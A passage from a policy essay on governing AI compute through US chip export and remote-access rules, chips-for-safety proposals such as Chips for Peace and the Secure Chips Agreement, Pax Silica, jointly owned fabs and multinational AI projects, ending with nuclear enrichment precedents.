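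12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758,

or about 750 chips. For Nvidia's newer B300, which has a TPP of 54,000, it is only about 220 chips. OpenAI had access to over 2,000 times the limit at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate.

The limit is also less than half the old exemption for small orders, though the exemption covered what one customer bought in a year, while the new limit covers the computing power available to all restricted companies at a data centre. Because TPP is a rate, the limit does not depend on how long the chips are used. A customer could use 700 H100s for years without crossing it, but would cross it by using 5,000 for a week.

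Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites whose networks let them share work as a single system. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is within the limit. If the sites pool their work, the total is about 12.7 million and the operator's suppliers need a licence. But a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators appears to stay below the limit at every one of them.

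Indirect use also counts. Holland & Knight explain that if a Japanese company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese client, or supplies the finished model to one, the data centre is providing access "for" that client. Operators therefore have to ask who their customers are and what they are doing.

The seller must obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its own customers, including for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt.

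The rule can also cover chips already in place. An operator needs a licence once it starts giving restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP, even if somebody else imported the chips years earlier. Sellers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this obligation, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

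Data centres that were already providing such access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define the "significant" computing power that triggers the deadline, but WilmerHale thinks the Bureau means the 12 million limit.

The rule has two gaps. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent from one. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users and must not generate new content, provided that the data centre supplies its computing power only for that purpose and someone files a report. But the same accelerators could train a language model, and a report filed in advance would not reveal a later switch.

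The Bureau also reinterpreted the 2023 rule. It now says a chip has always been "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user, with over half of the data centre's compute. An operator that rents 400 of its 600 H100s to one Chinese company would be under the new limit but could violate the older rule. The Bureau has told companies in violation to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable, and the Bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing gives operators a good argument against them. The legal basis for the new limit is also uncertain. The Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. An operator that loses a large customer would have reason to challenge the rule in court.

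### Five countries and the UAE

The November rule also brings back licensing by destination, on a smaller scale than the AI Diffusion Rule. Sending any advanced accelerator to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whatever its use, because US officials see a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The officials review each application individually and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls. The rule sets no quota, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries.

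Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need the licence, but their suppliers must file monthly reports. These list the parties, their parents, and the chips' model, TPP, quantity and final destination. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that Washington may penalise governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or further licence requirements. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

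A rule of July 2026 set separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. The country joined a group of favoured countries, but accelerators sent there still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The list includes UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. It also includes two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, but only for 270 days. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) reports that their approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau acts. To stay on the list, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval based on their record of compliance.

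Under the UAE's terms, a licence for an operator can take the place of a national quota, so two data centres in Abu Dhabi can have quite different access to chips depending on who runs them. Approved operators are still subject to the controls on end use. G42, for example, would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

### Licensing a purchase or licensing its use

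| Licence attaches to | Example | What it can tell US officials | What they can withdraw | Cost to customers in friendly countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination country | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | How many chips each country imports | Future shipments to the country | Competition for a national quota |
| Data-centre operator | UAE approved list | Who runs the chips and how securely | Future shipments to the operator | Vetting, and delay for newcomers |
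| Remote customer | 12 million TPP limit | Who rents the chips, if the operator checks properly | The customer's access, through the operator | Disclosure of owners and clients |

Rented access is much easier to take away than chips that have been sold. If the US government changes its mind about H200 sales, it can refuse the next licence, but Chinese buyers will keep the chips they have. A Chinese company that rents compute in Malaysia could lose it in February 2027 if the operator fails to get a licence. But the operator has to cut the customer off, and the US government's main leverage over a foreign operator is the operator's need for more American chips, so one that has finished expanding has less reason to comply.

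A rental can also reveal more than a sale. A seller learns who the buyer is, where the chips are going and how many there are. A data-centre operator also knows who is renting them, how many and for how long, though not necessarily what the customer is training. But little of this reaches the government routinely. Sellers must keep records of the data centre's checks and produce them on request. The monthly reports cover only shipments to American-owned buyers in the five countries. Officials would see much more if operators had to report their largest customers regularly, as sellers now report some shipments.

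For most customers in allied countries, a limit on Chinese renters is less of a burden than a national quota would have been. A Polish company can now build a large data centre without competing for part of a national quota of 50,000 chips, and if it has no Chinese customers, it mainly has to deal with paperwork. Companies in the five listed countries are worse off. A Brazilian cloud company must wait for a licence to buy accelerators for São Paulo, while an American competitor can install the same chips there without one. Brazilian start-ups may therefore rent from the American company, which would leave more of the country's compute under American control.

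## Chips supplied in return for safety commitments

The US licences of 2025 and 2026 depend mostly on who will own, run or rent the chips. A buyer doesn't have to show that it tests its models for dangerous abilities, or that its government could stop it from releasing one. Two proposals from 2024 would add safety conditions like these. States that produce advanced chips would sell them only to countries that regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and let outsiders check that they do.

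### Chips for Peace

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under international oversight. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests a similar exchange for AI. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states willing to keep the rules could join. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and coordinating their exports so that outsiders cannot undercut them.

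The domestic rules would cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers would test for specific dangerous capabilities before release. If a model had none, the agreement would not apply and each government could treat the model as it liked. Models with dangerous capabilities could still go on sale if safeguards and ordinary policing reduced the risk enough. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

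The core members would share benefits with others to compensate them for accepting the safety commitments. A poorer member might choose cheap access to finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for its own specialists, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help write these terms from the start, but also warns that a state could collect its chips and then leave the agreement. Reserving capacity in another member's data centre avoids much of that risk, because the host can switch it off.

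O'Keefe models the export controls on COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated such controls during the Cold War. Members would control exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and later perhaps of large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with a copy run the model). O'Keefe also wants formal procedures that restrain the most powerful members from acting alone.

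O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international regulator run their AI industries. O'Keefe instead proposes that members negotiate common standards, which a central body would publish and each state would write into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections. Members would also assess one another, as members do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Influential states would use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software, though O'Keefe does not specify who would vote on these penalties or by what majority.

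### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the nuclear precedent more closely. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) places restrictions on exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to fill the same role for AI. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that did not meet the new agency's safeguards.

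The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases. Governments would (1) give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, (2) add a chain of custody with random audits, (3) require security features on the chips, and (4) make chip supply depend on taking part in the agency. The earlier phases would help enforce export controls even if governments never reached the fourth. Belfield sees this as an advantage because nobody has to commit to the full bargain yet.

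The agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Its standards would draw on national rules for training runs above a threshold, which in 2024 was typically 10²⁶ operations. A developer planning such a run would notify its government, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let independent evaluators test it. The agency would monitor compliance first by comparing companies' published promises with independent findings, then by trying remote checks that do not reveal what a computer is working on, and eventually by visiting the largest data centres. Belfield expects this to be slow, because the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections.

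The participating states would control the chips, relying on evidence from the agency's monitoring. Belfield writes that they could reassess an excluded country if it came into compliance. This offers little assurance, because it includes no deadline, right of appeal or duty to resume sales. A government that had passed an expensive law to regain access might still have to wait for a political decision in Washington.

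Belfield argues that the threat to withhold chips would be effective because new generations arrive so quickly that stockpiles soon go out of date. This argument holds for a company trying to match the leaders, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a model's danger depends on its capabilities, not its rank. A country that lost its supply could still use its existing chips to train a model as dangerous as last year's best.

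### A Gulf importer as a test

The bargain is easiest to make with a country that needs chips, has little to offer in return and works with only one bloc. The United Arab Emirates is nearly the opposite of such a country. In 2024, Belfield named it and Saudi Arabia as large importers without an effective system for regulating frontier AI. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners are building Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, a one-gigawatt cluster on a campus planned for five gigawatts, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026). China's Alibaba also plans to expand its data centres in the country, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba to add data centres in Europe, Middle East amid AI push*.

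Subsidised access to models would hardly tempt a state as rich as the UAE, so suppliers would have to offer the chips themselves. At present, that is a powerful inducement. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) notes that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same US approvals. Alibaba has announced chips that it claims can train frontier models, so the UAE's alternatives may improve. The suppliers' influence is greatest before the campus is full.

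Alibaba's sites would cause more trouble. Belfield's agency would inspect firms and facilities, but the agreement would withhold chips from whole states. If Alibaba refused inspection and the UAE did not compel it, members would have to stop deliveries to Stargate, punishing OpenAI and Oracle for Alibaba's refusal. Members could instead certify each site separately. Stargate would then keep its supply, but the uninspected site could become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", where developers go to escape regulation, much as companies use tax havens. If that site ran on Chinese chips, the members' embargo would not affect it. The agreement would therefore have to require the UAE to pass laws covering every large data centre on its territory, including those whose chips came from outside the agreement.

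The US government has demanded concessions from the UAE in return for chips, but not the testing of frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* reports that licences for Nvidia and the American chipmaker Cerebras to supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia required the two countries to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department relaxed its terms for the UAE in July 2026, it cited the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. Mondaq also lists a commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology.

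A draft rule that the Commerce Department circulated in February 2026 came a little closer to the bargain. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equal to about 3,400 H100s by TPP, would have received quick approval. Buyers placing larger orders would have had to disclose how they used their data centres and admit American inspectors. For 200,000 or more chips in one country, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the operator would have had to invest in the United States. The Department withdrew the draft in March. Both proposals would need a right to enter foreign data centres in some form, but the inspectors under this rule would have checked export conditions, not the safety of models.

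### Pax Silica

The UAE also belongs to Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration on 12 December, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Qatar and the UAE signed it in January 2026.

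The Netherlands, home of ASML, at first stayed out of Pax Silica despite repeated American approaches, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). By late June it was on the list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and the European Commission had signed for the EU. The list also includes the Philippines, which in November had yet to sign a framework agreement, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The coalition thus includes the governments that O'Keefe and Belfield would need, those with authority over chip design, lithography, fabrication and high-bandwidth memory.

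The Pax Silica declaration does not make supply depend on AI safety. The signatories call trustworthy systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", but do not undertake to test models, regulate developers or admit inspectors. They promise to "endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to the technology of the AI economy, but do not define a trusted partner. They also agree to cooperate against unfair trade practices and to protect sensitive technology. The copy in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* has tougher wording about "countries or entities of concern" that does not appear in the Australian government's copy. Neither copy names China.

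Later texts have gone further on security but not on safety. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a statement that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and wider access to compute. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said at the time that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

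On 15 November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed to safeguard technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage, or whose misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security. They also planned five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI. Governments that wanted a safety condition could propose it in that group, but the Netherlands, Taiwan and the EU did not sign the declaration.

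| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members would do or have agreed to do | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, coordinate exports | Meet the agency's safeguards, track chips, withhold them from states that do not comply | Cooperate on supply chains, investment and the protection of technology |
| Who judges compliance | The central body's experts, other members and influential states | The agency monitors; participating states decide on supply | Nobody formally |
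| Penalty | Expulsion, with loss of chips and software | Loss of new advanced chips | None stated |
| Way back | Not set out | Participating states may reassess | Not set out |

Membership brings commercial advantages. The Atlantic Council mentions "concierge" help with buying American AI products, and a UAE minister told The National, in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), that his country could expect faster approval of its investments in the United States. However, membership does not replace an export licence. Singapore signed on the first day, but the US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced accelerators there, except for certain buyers linked to the United States.

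### Objections

Belfield expects critics to object, as they do to the NPT, that the arrangement divides the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. The AI Diffusion Rule has already caused similar resentment. According to the Atlantic Council, India, Singapore and the UAE objected to a middle tier that would keep them at least a generation behind. O'Keefe would address the complaint by letting most states join and rewarding them well for it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making exports conditional on safety checks built into the chips, and suggests that development banks subsidise such chips for health systems, farm advice and education.

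Money can reduce the inequality between rich and poor members but not the one between producers and buyers. A buyer that neglects its safety rules loses its chips, but nobody could easily withhold Nvidia's chips from American companies that did the same. When Belfield wrote, a presidential order required US developers to report their largest training runs. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* notes that the government later withdrew that order and that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. The United States would be asking others for commitments that its own developers did not have to make. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could in principle insist on equal treatment, since American chip designers depend on their companies, but they would risk their own exports and their alliance.

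The bargain could also deepen hostility with China. Belfield replies that it would be milder than the export controls of 2024, which cut China off completely, because it would offer a path to renewed supply. But Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, which would leave China no way to regain supply through it. The reply has also been weaker since January 2026, when the US government began to consider H200 sales to China case by case. Chinese companies can now obtain some advanced chips without any commitment on frontier safety, so China has less reason to offer one.

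O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined. JOLT Digest therefore proposes inviting countries that might become self-sufficient, even if they are not like-minded, because they might otherwise form a rival coalition. The best time to invite them is while they still want foreign chips, but that is also when the producers feel the least need to compromise.

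A third difficulty is keeping the producing states united, since any of them could profit by selling to a customer that the others refuse. Belfield thinks they would hold firm because a compute haven would undercut their own regulated companies and expose them to unsafe models. That motive is weak for a producer that regulates its companies lightly. Ryan Fedasiuk's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) relies instead on the cost of switching once a country has built its infrastructure on American chips and software. This would keep customers loyal more than it would producers, and Fedasiuk warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

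For now, the foreign direct product rule lets Washington forbid many of the sales a breakaway producer might want to make. Buyers have more reason to worry that Washington will change the terms. In the month of the second Pax Silica summit, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of member states, from its two newest models. Access returned on 1 July. On 20 November, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. A government deciding whether to pass a frontier AI law in exchange for chips would want a guarantee that a future president could not cancel the deliveries for unrelated reasons, and neither proposal includes one.

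## Jointly owned chip factories and computing clusters

A government that fears losing its supply of chips can try to own part of that supply. It might take a stake in a chip factory and gain some say over what the factory makes and who can buy it. It might share a cluster of accelerators with other states and help decide which models to train there. Or it might pay in advance for chips that a factory will make in two years, which secures a place in the queue but gives no control over the factory. Companies do the same things, mainly to protect their own supply. Joint ownership limits anyone's compute only if the owners also give something up, such as the right to build their own clusters.

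### The fabs in Dresden and Kumamoto

TSMC is building a fab in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, three European companies that need chips for cars and machinery. TSMC owns 70% of the joint company, ESMC, and each partner owns 10%. The German government is paying half of the €10 billion cost, according to dpa-AFX's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026). Construction is on schedule, and the equipment should arrive in the second half of 2027. The plant is expected to reach full output of 480,000 wafers a year by 2029, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024).

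TSMC operates the plant and supplies its manufacturing process, and future employees are already training at its headquarters in Taiwan. The partners' shares give them much less control. When the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2023), approved the share purchase, it found that the three partners would have "only limited access" to the plant's capacity. A partner that wanted to make the same chips elsewhere would still need TSMC's process.

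The owners designed the venture to secure supply. When they announced it, NXP (2023) and its partners said its purpose was to meet the future needs of the car industry and other manufacturers. Under the terms of the subsidy, any company can place orders, small firms and universities get special access, and in a crisis ESMC must give priority to products that the EU urgently needs.

The Dresden plant will make chips of the 28/22- and 16/12-nanometre generations. XM's *EU approves German state aid for $11 billion TSMC chip plant* describes these as slightly behind the technology used in AI chips, but the H100 is made with a process several generations newer. If the plant uses American equipment, the US foundry rule will still cover its 16/12-nanometre chips, so Washington could restrict the plant's customers more easily than Bosch or Infineon could.

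TSMC's other big joint venture is in Kumamoto, Japan. TSMC owned 72.65% of it at the end of 2025, and the minority owners include Sony, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso. The first fab there makes older types of chip and began volume production in late 2024. The venture gives the partners a nearby source of chips, but in 2025 it had an operating loss of NT$14.2 billion on sales of NT$14.8 billion.

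A second Kumamoto fab, now under construction, could matter much more for AI. TSMC first planned to make 6- to 12-nanometre chips in it, but told the Japanese government in February 2026 that it would make 3-nanometre chips instead. The investment will rise from $12.2 billion to $17 billion, according to The Japan News' *TMSC to Produce 3-Nanometer Semiconductors in Kumamoto Pref* (2026), and the prime minister promised support on grounds of economic security. TSMC's *Business Report* (2026) attributes the change to demand for AI. Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026) gives the planned capacity as 15,000 wafers a month. About 60 processors as large as the H100's fit on a wafer, so a plant that made nothing else could produce

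15,000 × 12 × 60 ≈ 10.8 million

processors a year, before defects. In practice some of the output will go to cars and robots, and the accelerators would still need HBM and advanced packaging.

The majority stake seems to go to whichever partner brings the technology. In August 2026, TSMC and Sony announced another Kumamoto venture to make image sensors, a field that Sony leads. Fukuoka Now's *Sony and TSMC establish ¥747 billion Kumamoto sensor venture* reports that Sony will own about 60% and TSMC about 40%, and that the production lines will go into Sony's plant. A government that brings only money to a 3-nanometre fab would therefore probably get a minority stake.

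The minority owners of the second Kumamoto fab could restrain others only if they had a right to refuse customers. TSMC can normally outvote them, so the Japanese government would have to make this veto a condition of its support. The German subsidy came with the opposite condition. A veto over one plant would achieve little, because a customer turned away in Kumamoto could place the same order in Taiwan or Arizona. The agreement would have to cover all of TSMC's advanced fabs, and probably Samsung's and Intel's too, which would make it closer to a licensing system than to a joint venture.

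### Buying a place in the queue

Most companies that want accelerators own no part of a fab and compete for contracts instead. A customer may put down a deposit or promise to pay for a minimum number of wafers whether it needs them or not, which lets the manufacturer build a new fab with less fear that demand will disappear. According to CNAS, long contracts now commit much of the capacity for both logic and memory, so a latecomer may be unable to buy more at any price. Customers had booked all of TSMC's fourth Arizona fab before construction began.

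In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand was about three times what the company could produce. Because of this shortage, TSMC's choice of customers helps determine which AI companies can grow. It reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even if they pay less, in case AI demand collapses. It reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's accelerators. These decisions may have reduced Google's supply of chips. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's production in 2026 from four million chips to three million, reportedly because of a lack of packaging capacity.

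A company with reserved capacity can also move it from one product to another. In March 2026, while uncertainty over the rules was holding up H200 sales to China, Nvidia switched some of its capacity at TSMC to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered. The delay was enough to redirect the wafers to American customers without the US government having to refuse the sales.

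Governments could buy the same kind of claim for a joint cluster or a public reserve of compute. While chips are scarce, this would leave fewer for everyone else. But a large, dependable order encourages TSMC to build more fabs, so the purchase might increase the total supply within a few years.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to buy less

The biggest buyers could slow AI development by agreeing to order fewer chips, but this is legally risky because US antitrust law is especially strict about agreements between competitors to limit output. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had entered an illegal agreement by publicly backing slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements are weak evidence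 of an agreement, but a signed pact on chip orders would give the plaintiffs a much stronger case.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could explain how companies may share test results, but it probably could not authorise them to set quotas for one another. A limit on chips would be legally safer if governments imposed it and each company only obeyed the law.

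Joint fabs raise a similar problem because they may shut out other customers. The Bundeskartellamt was satisfied that the Dresden venture would not do so, partly because GlobalFoundries has a large competing fab in the same city. A joint venture at 3 nanometres would have very few competitors, so owners who planned to turn customers away could expect more resistance from competition authorities.

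### Shared clusters led by the United States

Proposals for shared clusters often take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. Governments founded it because its machines had become too expensive for small countries to build alone. A "CERN for AI" would pool money for training clusters in the same way. But Belfield points out that CERN's research has little military use, so rival states can work there together, whereas a frontier AI cluster would be a strategic asset and a target for spies. Belfield prefers the model of the F-35 fighter, an American project that allies joined in three tiers, which reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received and how soon it got the aircraft.

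Under Belfield's plan, the United States, allied democracies and AI companies would form a partnership to order the next generation of accelerators in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model under strict security. If this worked, they would repeat it with each new generation. Chipmakers would eventually sell their newest accelerators first, or only, to the partnership, which could pass on its older ones when it upgraded. Private developers could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's, but without the newest chips they would have a strong reason to join. Belfield thinks this could reduce the number of frontier efforts "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" without a ban on private training.

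Belfield ranks the partnership above private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but ranks it last on feasibility. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies, whose main protection would be their ability to withdraw.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, suggest a precedent that gave allies formal votes. In 1964, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own a global system of communications satellites. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could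 delay those decisions but not block them permanently. In return for these favourable terms, the United States agreed to renegotiate later, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40%.

MacAskill and Hadshar left the membership and voting shares of an AI version to later work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from the organisation that published their paper, proposes both. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would have no founder's vote because the note leaves it out of the group to make China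 more likely to join.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and other states and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

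The two-thirds vote may protect allies less than it seems to, because companies could buy equity but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the American share of the votes that remain would be at least

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%,

which is just over two-thirds. The allies would then have to rely on the separate count of founders, and the draft treaty attached to the note omits it.

The plan's rules on compute would give allies more protection. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. Each state would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

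Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it. Non-members that observed the same limit would receive access to models and a share of the profits, and those that did not would lose all AI-related trade. The project would train models on perhaps three to ten times as much compute as anyone otherwise would, so it could speed up AI development even while removing competitors. According to the note, this risk would be acceptable in exchange for more control over when to stop.

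### A partnership of mid-sized states

The United States would lead or dominate both of these projects. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project for mid-sized states that have good researchers and some data centres but cannot reach the frontier alone. It puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. These shares are rough because they come from a dataset of clusters that must omit a great deal. The dataset lists about 1.08 million H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, well below Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone two months later.

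Pooling makes the most sense for training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries save money by sharing that cost, and each can then run its own copies. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $20.6 billion in 2028, and they think almost no mid-sized state could keep up alone.

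Europe already has machines that it could pool. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 accelerators, and France's Alice Recoque was due in 2026. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues also expected five European "gigafactories", each with over 100,000 accelerators, by 2027. If all of these were Nvidia B300s, each worth about 3.4 H100s by TPP, the five sites together would have

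500,000 × 3.4 = 1.7 million

Europe's planned gigafactories would have as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI had in December 2025. OpenAI's compute has been growing so fast that Europe may be years behind the leading American developer even if the gigafactories open on time and work on a single project.

Combining sites in different countries would add to the delay. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. A long training run would also displace other scientific research that uses the public supercomputers.

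The partnership would still be subject to American chip controls. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from US companies. The US government could therefore stop the partners from expanding their cluster, even though they would own it.

### Fewer projects, more participants

Pooling reduces the number of frontier projects only if the members close their own. Belfield would get them to do this by controlling who gets the newest chips, and Forethought would use a treaty. The partnership of mid-sized states has no such provision, and if it succeeded, it would add a frontier developer to those in the United States and China. Its members would gain independence, but a safety agreement would have to cover one more project.

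Even a single shared project would give more states access to compute. Under the Forethought plan, every member could buy frontier chips, and the plan invites China to join. China could thus get accelerators that it cannot now buy under US export rules, in return for a promise to keep its own training below the limit. The organisation would need to be able to verify that China kept this promise. The eight founders other than the United States would also each host about 6% of the project's compute, on average. A host that left could seize its share of the chips and run them for years unless the kill switch worked.

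Know-how is even harder to take back. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, and by the 1980s regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat were competing with it. The shared information may have helped these rivals, though MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that it produced them. In AI, the leading companies rely more on trade secrets than on patents, so engineers who return home take valuable knowledge with them. A joint project would also give spies more people to recruit. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

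Abecassis and colleagues see the spread of technology as an advantage, and argue that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold it from everyone else. This gives mid-sized countries a good reason to join, but a government worried about dangerous models could object on equally good grounds.

Members can limit the spread of chips and models by keeping both in one place and sharing only access to the model. Belfield's partnership could work this way. Its clusters would be in the United States under American security, and users elsewhere would reach the model over a network. But the allies would then have few alternatives if the US government changed its mind, and that risk makes part-ownership attractive to them. The states behind Urenco and Eurodif, two multinational uranium enrichment companies, also had to choose between sharing a plant's output and sharing its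 technology.

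## What multinational uranium enrichment did and did not prevent

Governments first considered taking dangerous nuclear work out of national control in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, doubted that inspectors could police nationally owned plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every "intrinsically dangerous" operation itself. Countries could do the safe work under licence, with little inspection. The Authority would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and keep searching for new ones. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors who found one would not need to establish its purpose.

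Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. It was also building its own bomb, which it first tested in 1949. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

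Baruch was asking the Soviet Union, which was behind, to stop developing nuclear weapons while the United States kept its advantage for the time being. Under Forethought's plan for a US-led AI project, the United States would ask something similar of China.

### Urenco

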